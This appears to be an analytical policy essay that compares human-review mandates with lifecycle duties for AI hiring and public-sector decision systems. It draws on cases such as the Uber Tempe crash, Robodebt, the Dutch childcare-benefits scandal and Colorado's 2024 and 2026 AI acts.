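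Canada introduced a public register of federal AI systems in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences*. Agencies use 86% of the systems internally, mostly for efficiency. The entries describe the technology but leave out how much discretion staff have, how they are trained and how uncertain the results are. They conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". An internal system can still affect outsiders, for instance if a clerk sees its score before deciding on a benefit. The entry may not give the claimant enough information to object.

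These evaluations judge documents, and none compares the number of wrong decisions before and after an agency completed an assessment, so they can't show whether assessments prevent harm. An agency can complete an assessment, find a serious risk and launch the system anyway. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025), who studied an assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California, think the most important question is how organisations respond to the evidence an assessment produces.

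### After release

Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, shows that repairing a system at its source can help many people. Until 2018, the county's assessor valued homes with simple formulas and undocumented manual adjustments, and owners of cheap homes paid too much of the tax. A new assessor then introduced a machine-learning system with better data. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied the system's introduction in Chicago in 2021 and in the suburbs over the next two years, comparing each area with those that did not yet have it.

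In Chicago, Liu's estimates imply that a $200,000 home had been assessed about 54% higher, relative to its price, than a $543,000 home. The new system cut that gap to about 24%. At Chicago's tax rates, the change would save the owner of the cheaper home roughly $660 a year.

In the southern suburbs, the same system made no detectable difference. Prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods had nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive had risen by about a quarter. Assessments stayed fixed between revaluations, so the excess on cheap homes shrank by nearly a fifth. Then the boom stalled, and the new values turned out too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest.

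An audit would have found that the system worked well in Chicago but was useless in the suburbs. Liu concludes that auditors should check systems when the market changes instead of on fixed dates. New York requires an audit every year. The AI Act requires developers to collect data continuously, but doesn't specify what change in the data should prompt a review. An employer could set its own trigger for a new test, such as a one-fifth rise in the share of applicants with career gaps. Otherwise, it would find out about a change up to a year late, after another 10,000 people had applied.

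Medicine has the longest experience of monitoring after release. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues examined the reports of harm that the US Food and Drug Administration had received for about 950 AI medical devices. They judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing whether the devices were safe and effective. A report usually describes one incident, such as a missed diagnosis, so these reports are a poor way to detect that a model has become slightly less accurate for one group of patients.

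Device makers act on some of the faults they learn about. A 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, which suggests that checks before sale missed faults that early use exposed. The count doesn't measure how much harm the recalls prevented or how many faulty devices were never recalled. Still, a maker has to correct or withdraw a recalled device, whereas an employer in New York can publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool.

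### Why the AI Act has no record yet

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems are much broader than New York's, but they have not yet applied. They were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, this year's amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. So no hiring-tool developer has had to file a conformity assessment or report a serious incident under the Act, and researchers have no results to evaluate.

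Late standards were one reason for the delay. The Act sets general goals, such as adequate accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. A developer that follows an officially published "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable, says that the Commission asked in May 2023 for these standards to be ready by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then another in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

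A developer can comply without a standard, but it has to decide for itself what counts as accurate enough and persuade an authority if challenged. The first standard won't help much with that decision because it covers how a company organises its work, not how well its product performs. Even if the other standards arrive in 2027, useful evidence about hiring tools is unlikely before 2029, since authorities will need to collect at least a year of reports before anyone can study them.

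Supporters can't yet claim that the Act prevents harm, but New York's experience doesn't show that it will fail. The Act classifies a hiring tool as high-risk largely because of its intended use, so an employer can't avoid the Act's duties simply by giving the tool's score a weight of 30% in the hiring decision. The Act also imposes duties on developers, which New York's law does not.

### How such duties fail, and what might help

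Developers of hiring tools will assess themselves under the AI Act. New York instead requires an independent audit, but the employer hires and pays the auditor and can keep the results private. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' sample stated whether each tool had "passed", and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The independence requirement would be more effective if auditors had to send every report to the regulator, regardless of the result. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a public repository that keeps old audits, because some employers replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address.

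A company can also produce documents in place of tests. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for human oversight under the AI Act, and all seven examine procedures, records or features. One checks that a person can take control at any time, but not that she would notice when she should. They do list proper tests for accuracy and robustness, so regulators could reasonably also ask for results from tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors.

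Employers often can't inspect the tools they are responsible for. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe hiring systems that combine one company's CV reader with another's ranking model and the employer's own cut-off. The combination may discriminate even when each part looks fair alone. New York puts every duty on the employer, and developers may cite trade secrets to refuse to help with an audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi want audits of the whole system as the employer uses it, and more disclosure from developers.

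An employer can test a lot without that disclosure. It could take 500 real CVs, add a two-year career gap to a copy of each, and run both versions through the tool. If the copies scored 12 points lower on average, the employer would have found the penalty without seeing the model or knowing anyone's ethnicity. The employer's contract would have to allow such tests, and it would still need the developer to remove the penalty. But the test would probably take an afternoon, and it is the only check here that would almost certainly have revealed what happened to the applicant with 41 points.

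Weak regulators are harder to fix. The comptroller urged New York's enforcement department to make more use of the city's technology office. According to Smart Cities Dive, a follow-up audit in August 2026 found that the technology office had not finished its own procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias in the AI that the city uses. Governments also break their own disclosure rules. Johnson (2026) reports that many Australian federal agencies were failing to meet their duty to publish statements about their use of AI.

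Public registers would make a small regulator's job easier. New York's inspectors don't know which employers use screening tools, so they can't tell a missing audit from an unnecessary one. The city could require every large employer to declare which tools it uses and, if it claims an exemption, how much weight it gives the tool's score, so that inspectors have a specific claim to check. Mandatory incident reporting also helps, because companies must disclose problems themselves instead of waiting for the regulator to find them. But unless the law also requires testing, companies that don't look for errors have an advantage, because they have fewer to report.

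General-purpose models cause the most basic difficulty. The developer of a screening tool can test it because its purpose is known, but a chatbot's developer can't test every use that customers might invent, such as ranking 10,000 CVs. An agent that chooses its own steps is even harder to test in advance. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, and instead pointed developers to a code of practice, which doesn't bring the same presumption of compliance.

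Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can legally become its provider and take on all the developer's duties. If an employer uses a subscription chatbot to rank people, for example, this rule can make the employer responsible for the ranking. But the employer would then also have to document training data that it has never seen.

The employer can at least test the combination it controls, which consists of the model, its written instructions and the cut-off. The 500 pairs of CVs would work as well on a chatbot as on a purpose-built tool. Changing one sentence of the instructions or an update by the chatbot's developer could change the scores, so the employer would have to repeat the test each time. The developer would therefore have to tell the employer when the model has changed.

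## Who answers when a decision is wrong

An employer that tests its tool and hears about every update will still reject some people wrongly. Who has to explain the rejection, correct it or pay for it depends on the law and on what went wrong.

### One rejection, four causes

Suppose one of these things happened to the applicant with 41 points:

- The developer trained the tool on past hires, few of whom had career gaps.
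- The developer built the tool to rank warehouse workers, and the employer used it to hire accountants.
- The developer replaced the language model inside the tool in May, and a CV that would have scored 65 in April now scored 41.
- The tool marked her score as unreliable, and the recruiter confirmed the rejection without looking.

The table assumes simple versions of both kinds of rule. The mandate requires the employer to have a competent recruiter review every rejection and explain it on request. The lifecycle duties require the developer and the employer to test, document, monitor and repair the tool. Under both, a regulator can fine whoever neglects their duties, but neither gives the applicant a right to damages.

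| Cause | Who must | Mandate alone | Lifecycle duties alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed training data | Explain | The recruiter, who doesn't know about the data | The developer, to the regulator | The employer, with the developer's information |
| | Correct | The recruiter, if she notices | The developer, for later applicants | The recruiter for this applicant, the developer for later ones |
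| | Pay | Nobody, if the review was genuine | The developer, if it tested badly | The developer, if it tested badly |
| Use outside the intended purpose | Explain | The recruiter, who may not know the purpose | The employer, to the regulator | The employer, to the applicant and the regulator |
| | Correct | The recruiter, one file at a time | The employer, by ending that use | The employer, by ending that use and reviewing the files again |
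| | Pay | Nobody, if the review was genuine | The employer | The employer |
| Update that changed scores | Explain | The recruiter, who may not know of the update | The developer, to the regulator | The employer, if the developer told it about the update |
| | Correct | The recruiter, if she notices | The developer, by repairing the tool | The developer repairs the tool and the recruiter reopens the file |
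| | Pay | Nobody, if the review was genuine | The developer, if it didn't test the update | The developer, if it didn't test the update |
| Rubber-stamping | Explain | The employer, since the recruiter has no reasons of her own | Nobody | The employer |
| | Correct | The employer, through a proper review | Nobody | The employer, through a proper review |
| | Pay | The employer | Nobody | The employer, and the developer if its design prevented real review |

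Every payment in the table is a fine, so the money goes to the state. The applicant gets nothing even where both kinds of rule apply, unless another law gives her a claim.

The oversight mandate deals well with rubber-stamping, because a recruiter who approves the tool's decisions without reviewing them breaches it. But if the tool is at fault, a recruiter can review the applicant's file honestly and miss the problem, and nobody is in breach because the mandate places no duties on the developer. Lifecycle duties do apply to the developer, but they don't require anyone to read the applicant's file, so nobody is accountable under them for ignoring it.

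Combining the rules fills most of the gaps in explanation and correction, as long as the two companies share information. The employer can't explain an update it never heard about, and the developer won't learn of the applicant's case unless the employer passes on her complaint. Article 86 of the AI Act provides part of this connection by letting people harmed by a high-risk system ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Constantino argues that the Act's oversight duties must also bind developer and deployer together, since compliance by only one would defeat their purpose, but admits that nobody yet knows whether the duties will be applied that way.

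### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had less practice flying by hand. One pilot raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its readings and stopped the stall warning, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

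American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A typical one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors. Elish connects this focus on the pilots to certification standards, under which an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Once it has done that, the pilot is the only part of the system that can still fail. A screening tool with a certified override button could put a recruiter in the same position, because the tool would have worked correctly and the failure to press the button would be hers.

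### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* notes that the software first warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash rather than prevent it, and relied on the driver instead.

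The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez was looking down until about one second before impact. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, according to records. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and she was looking at work messages. The NTSB named her distraction by her personal phone as the probable cause.

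The driver could very likely have prevented the crash. Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the software detected her, and nothing blocked the view. A car travelling at 45 mph can stop on a dry road in roughly 200 feet, including reaction time.

But Uber had made such inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. In less than a year it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, but it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars unless someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and weak measures against complacency, as well as Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

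Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020 and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reports. Only she got a criminal record, but Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and Arizona's governor stopped the company's tests in the state. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* therefore goes too far in claiming that the law failed to hold Uber accountable at all.

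Vasquez fits Elish's concept only in part, because she could have stopped the car and watching the road was her main job. But Uber had much more control over how likely such a crash was. When it resumed testing, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and installed a camera system that chimed and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away. In a simulation of the crash, its newer software braked in time. Vasquez could not have made any of those changes. Punishing her may make other safety drivers more careful, but it doesn't make it easier to watch an empty road for hours.

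### How a reviewer shields a company

Nobody is likely to prosecute a recruiter for rejecting the wrong applicant. She probably won't have to pay damages either, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. She may still lose her job, or the employer may tell the applicant that "human error" was to blame and leave the AI tool unchanged.

Social workers who use risk scores face a harsher version of this problem. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer, points out that they get blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule a score and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow a discriminatory score. Htin argues that a regulator who requires people to do a task they can't do reliably is in effect requiring them to break the law. That seems right for a recruiter with nine seconds per file, but not for one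 with the time and information to do the job.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the careless use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies make their products look better for the environment than they are. It repeats Green's warning that oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability" for harm.

If a job applicant sues for discrimination, the recruiter's signature on the decision won't help the employer much, since the employer answers for her decisions too. The signature helps more with rules limited to solely automated decisions, because the employer can say that they don't apply. It also helps the developer of the scoring tool, which can say that its score was only advice and that the recruiter made the decision. The recruiter's review may therefore protect the developer more than the employer.

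### The problem of many hands

Lifecycle duties make it harder to blame the nearest employee, but they can spread responsibility so widely that nobody seems responsible enough to blame. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but reported that it hadn't, so the technician gave another dose.

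Elish cites the same machine as a case in which the operator was not blamed. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. It was still hard to say which programmers and executives were responsible. That difficulty matters for punishing individuals, but a patient who wants compensation needs only one company that has to pay.

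The problem is worse if the people responsible work for different companies. Suppose the screening tool combines one company's CV reader with another's ranking model. The reader misreads a date and deducts 10 points from the applicant's score, and the ranking model wrongly deducts 12 for her career gap. With neither error she would have scored 63, above the employer's cut-off of 60. Correcting only the reader's error would give her 51, and correcting only the ranking model's would give her 53. Each company can truthfully say that she would have missed the interview even if its own product had worked. Courts have ways of dealing with two sufficient causes, but the applicant would first have to discover both errors.

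*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* argues that the more a person and a system exchange information, the harder it is to tell who caused the result. A recruiter who discusses an applicant with a chatbot over 20 messages may make a better decision than one who only sees a score. But if the decision is wrong, even a complete log may not show which message mattered. The paper calls this trade-off unavoidable. Employers can reduce it by recording the recruiter's own view before the conversation starts, which at least shows whether she changed her mind.

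**Compliance as a defence.** Texas protects developers from liability under its AI law if they follow the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, or another nationally recognised one. The screening tool's developer could follow the framework, record that people with career gaps might lose points, decide that the risk was acceptable and later use that record in its defence. This protection encourages companies to adopt good procedures, but it's too generous if it covers a company that found a fault and didn't fix it.

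**Duties to the regulator.** Most lifecycle duties are owed to a regulator. If the regulator fines the developer for poor testing, the applicant may never hear about it. If it does nothing, she usually can't make it act. A complaint may help start an investigation, but the investigation is about the tool rather than her case.

Even a prompt repair may come too late for her. If the developer removes the career-gap penalty in June, applicants whom the employer rejected in May remain rejected. The AI Act requires developers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks its rules, but it doesn't require deployers to reconsider their earlier decisions. Legislators could add that duty. At five minutes each, rereading her application and the 200 others would take the employer about 17 hours, far less than reading all 10,000. The employer would have to keep the files and scores long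 enough to identify the affected applicants.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had few human checks before it issued a debt, but people did catch its errors later. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spread the annual income in a person's tax record evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight in which she had honestly reported none.

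The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. According to Constantino, the Federal Court criticised the government for relying on the system without a person to check the results. Constantino thinks that proper oversight might have prevented the worst consequences, but that depends on what powers the staff had. An official whose job was to confirm the division by 26 would have approved the same debts, while one who could demand payslips or refuse to use an average would have stopped many of them.

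Appeals worked for some people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that tribunal members rejected income averaging in many cases and that several oversight bodies held inquiries. The scheme still continued until November 2019. A claimant could get her own debt cancelled while the department used the same method on the next person, because nobody was required to fix the system after a successful appeal.

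The government also had system-level checks, including legal advice, Cabinet scrutiny and an ombudsman. They failed partly because officials gave false or incomplete information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that in 2015 Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that in 2017 Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman. She had concealed legal advice that the scheme was unlawful, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. An impact assessment that relied on the same officials could have failed in the same way.

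The government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion in 2020 and cancelled all debts it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. Repayment couldn't undo all the harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that began in 2022, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024) reports that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, broke the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence. It cleared Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when officials proposed the robodebt scheme, of serious corrupt conduct because he was entitled to rely on his department's advice.

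Blame therefore reached much higher than the front-line staff, unlike in Tempe. One reason may be that Robodebt's faults emerged over years of complaints and inquiries, whereas Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a dramatic accident. But the first to take the blame were the people who received the debts, who initially had to prove that they had done nothing wrong.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

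The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefit, began using software in 2013 to give claims a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why the software had picked a claim, and that not having Dutch nationality could raise the score.

A parent who received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to return the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Parents could appeal to a human judge, but for years judges applied the same harsh reading of the law.

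The case is strong evidence against relying on a nominal reviewer, though the software was only one cause. Many families came under suspicion through fraud investigations into childcare agencies, and the repayment rule would have hurt people however officials had selected them. A better-informed official might have noticed that a claim was honest or a mistake trivial. The official would also have needed the authority to demand only €100 from a parent who really had underpaid by that amount.

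Data protection law also imposed system-level duties and already restricted the use of nationality, but the Dutch data protection authority enforced it late. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing, so one part of the state paid another. The government had resigned over the scandal that January, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and many waited years for a full settlement.

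In both countries the state eventually paid, and it had the money to do so. A rejected job applicant has a weaker claim against a private employer, and a small developer may go bankrupt before anyone can sue it.

### What EU liability law adds

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover products that companies put on the market after that date. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, even if the product worked when it was sold.

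The directive helps claimants who can't see how an AI system works. According to Htin, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to explain how the system caused the harm, the court presumes the causal link and the developer has to rebut it. The claimant still has to show that the link is likely, so complexity alone isn't enough, but she doesn't need to reconstruct the model's reasoning.

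The directive would suit a case like Herzberg's but not that of the applicant with 41 points, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so she might have a claim if the rejection caused an illness. A lost interview alone doesn't count, and according to the preamble, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't trigger liability either.

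The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have covered more kinds of harm. It was meant to help people suing for fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, could have presumed that the fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The applicant may have lost less than it seems. Wilson and colleagues point out that the proposed directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe their systems that way. Its preamble also excluded harm that followed a human's assessment if the AI had only given advice. The recruiter saw the scores and chose the interviewees, so the employer would probably have argued that the directive didn't apply.

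She still has two other routes in the EU. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of its rules. This might help if the recruiter rubber-stamped the rejection and the employer offered no safeguards. Discrimination law might help with the skewed training data if the career-gap penalty mostly affected women. She may have no claim under either if an update lowered scores at random or a warehouse tool was bad at judging accountants.

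### Redefining negligence

Negligence law could reach both companies without a new directive, because it asks whether someone took reasonable care. American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the tool penalises career gaps, and that if it does, 201 applicants each lose an interview worth €500. The expected loss is 0.1 × 201 × €500, or €10,050. Testing pairs of CVs for the penalty might cost €150 in staff time, so an employer that skipped the test would be negligent. Having a recruiter read all 10,000 applications would cost about €25,000, so skipping that would not be negligent if this were the only harm. These figures are invented, but they show why the formula tends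 to favour tests over universal review.

Htin worries about cases where the burden can't be defined. If a hospital buys software because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, doctors may be unable to check its answers. A court might then find that nobody was careless, or blame someone just because the result was bad. Htin would therefore require the deployer to design the work around what people can do and to train them on how the system fails. The developer would have to show that its system was robust and that people could oversee it. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures.

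If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, Htin would have courts presume the developer was negligent. The developer could rebut this by showing that it had followed a recognised standard. The presumption would help the applicant, since the developer has the evidence. The rebuttal would undo some of that help, because following a risk-management standard is weak evidence that this tool doesn't penalise carers. Courts would do better to treat compliance as one piece of evidence and ask for the test results as well.

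*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* suggests a way of sharing liability, based on British asbestos cases. Workers had developed a fatal cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and doctors could not tell whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay damages in proportion to the exposure it had caused.

This would stop companies from escaping liability by blaming each other, and the recruiter would usually not be liable. But if the developer owed 60% and had gone bankrupt, the applicant would lose that 60%. Parliament changed the rule for this cancer within months, so that a victim could recover the full sum from any responsible employer, which could then claim the other employers' shares from them. That rule would be better for the applicant but harsher on whichever company still has money. Legislators can also set the shares in advance, as Colorado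 has tried to do with its rule on fault between developers and deployers.

### Harms that remain uncovered

Negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses when the parties have no contract, so the applicant might fail even if she proved that the developer had been careless. She would also have to prove a loss. If the employer interviews 500 people for 20 jobs, an average interviewee has a one in 25 chance of being hired. If the job is worth €12,500 more than her next-best option, that chance is worth €500, which is less than a lawyer would charge to review the case.

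The 201 applicants together lost about €100,000, enough to make a joint claim worthwhile if the law allows one and they can find each other. Most will never learn that the same penalty affected them. The employer could identify them from its records, but without a duty to notify them, it has good reason not to.

Even a perfect liability system would not compensate a job applicant whom a well-tested tool scored wrongly and a competent recruiter then rejected in good faith, because nobody broke a rule. Making companies pay for every honest hiring mistake would be excessive, but reopening her application would cost far less. A second review would not require her to prove fault or the employer to admit it, but she would have to request it before someone else got the job.

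## Colorado's switch from one approach to the other

Colorado has passed a law taking each approach to hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions. Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, relied mainly on lifecycle duties. In May 2026, before that act took effect, the legislature replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which mainly requires that people be told about the software and allowed to ask for a human review. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Either act would cover the employer with 10,000 applicants.

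### The act that never applied

The 2024 act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination by AI systems. This covered risks they could reasonably foresee as well as those they knew about. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*, which postponed the act, reprints its main duties. The employer would have had to:

- run a risk-management programme and keep it up to date for as long as it used the tool;
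- complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification;
- review the tool every year to make sure that it wasn't causing discrimination;
- tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the tool had discriminated.

Developers had to supply the information for these assessments and report foreseeable risks of discrimination to their customers and the attorney general. If the attorney general sued a company that had done all this, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care, though the state could try to prove otherwise.

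SB 24-205 also gave rejected applicants the right to get the principal reasons for the decision, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The 2026 act kept a version of that review but dropped most of the law's other duties, so Colorado's switch was only partial.

The legislature first postponed the 2024 act from February to 30 June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and on 27 April a federal court blocked its enforcement. Legislators introduced the replacement four days later. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction.

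### What the new act requires

According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act leaves out several requirements, including the duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. It keeps some lifecycle duties, mostly for developers.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | No new one; existing discrimination law still applies |
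| What the developer tells the employer | Whatever an impact assessment needs, and foreseeable risks | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions for human review, and material updates |
| Who looks for unfair effects | The employer, every year | Nobody has to |
| What applicants learn beforehand | That the employer uses the system | That the employer uses the system, which a prominent public notice can tell them |
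| What a rejected applicant gets | Principal reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | A description of the tool's role within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

The act applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. As Zweifel-Keegan points out, small companies and nonprofits have to comply too, whereas California's rules don't cover most small companies.

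The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in the Senate's text of 6 May, defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than most laws do. The House amended the bill two days later. In the Senate's text, the employer must choose a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and that person must:

1. consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
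2. have training in how to conduct the review;
3. not default to the system's output;
4. have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

The developer doesn't have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets for this purpose.

The third element of Colorado's text is unusual because it requires the reviewer to resist automation bias, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of it. Resisting the bias is a better goal but harder to check, and the bill doesn't require employers to test reviewers with planted errors.

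### When the recruiter has seen the score

An employer could try to escape the act by saying that its recruiter decided and the score was only background. The attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, make this difficult. They presume that a score, rank or recommendation about a person materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process" (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

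In one example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because she saw the score while deciding. She can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review, but she couldn't if she had simply hired the top name on a ranked list.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

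- independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct a review of her own;
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts. This seems to have changed during drafting. In August, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explained, the draft presumption applied only if the output was consistent with the final outcome. The adopted wording covers more employers, but it may also encourage token disagreement with the output. For example, a recruiter could interview five low scorers at random just to create a record of independence.

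The presumption settles only whether the act covers the tool, not whether anybody discriminated. But if the employer rebuts it, the applicant loses her rights to an explanation and a review under this act. As in Britain, she then has no right to a second look if a competent recruiter read her file and wrongly rejected her. Colorado's advantage is that the employer has to produce the evidence, and an employer whose recruiter opened only the top 500 files has none for the other 9,500.

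An employer must also give notice before using the tool, when it can't yet know whether its evidence will withstand scrutiny. Many employers will probably post the notice anyway, since a link on the careers page costs almost nothing.

### Business groups and consumer groups

The law firm Lathrop GPM says businesses criticised the 2024 act for its broad risk-management duties and its impact assessments. The new act removed both, and business groups then criticised its scope and timing.

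In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the attorney general to exclude tools that only inform a person who keeps full authority and exercises independent judgment, even if that person often agrees with the tool. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. It warned that vague wording could disrupt routine hiring and leave companies with different rules in each state.

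The Chamber has a point about agreement, because a recruiter with a good tool should agree with it most of the time. But its proposal would let employers decide whether their recruiters exercise independent judgment, and the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed discriminatory advice often enough to reverse their own preferences. The presumption is a reasonable answer to both concerns. An employer whose recruiters do exercise independent judgment can show it, but has to keep records to do so.

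The business case is stronger on timing. Writing for the Chamber in October, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind the attorney general later. Crenshaw also said that the attorney general's department had produced no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banks and other businesses also complained about the short timetable at a hearing on 26 October and said the rules might conflict with existing laws. Employers have known the act's main duties since May, but the rules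 take effect only 43 days after they are adopted.

Consumer advocates, by contrast, urged stronger rules. The privacy group EPIC did so alongside the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocates Fairplay, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the October hearing. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people invited to appeal must also be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision and records of what reviewers considered.

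Advocates can also point out that the repealed act required employers to look for discrimination that no applicant had complained about. A right to request a review cannot replace that duty, because people have to suspect a problem before they request one. Businesses can reply that much of the search might have been paperwork. New York's audits and Canada's impact assessments give this argument some support, though New York's law also shows that a duty achieves little when the regulator hardly enforces it.

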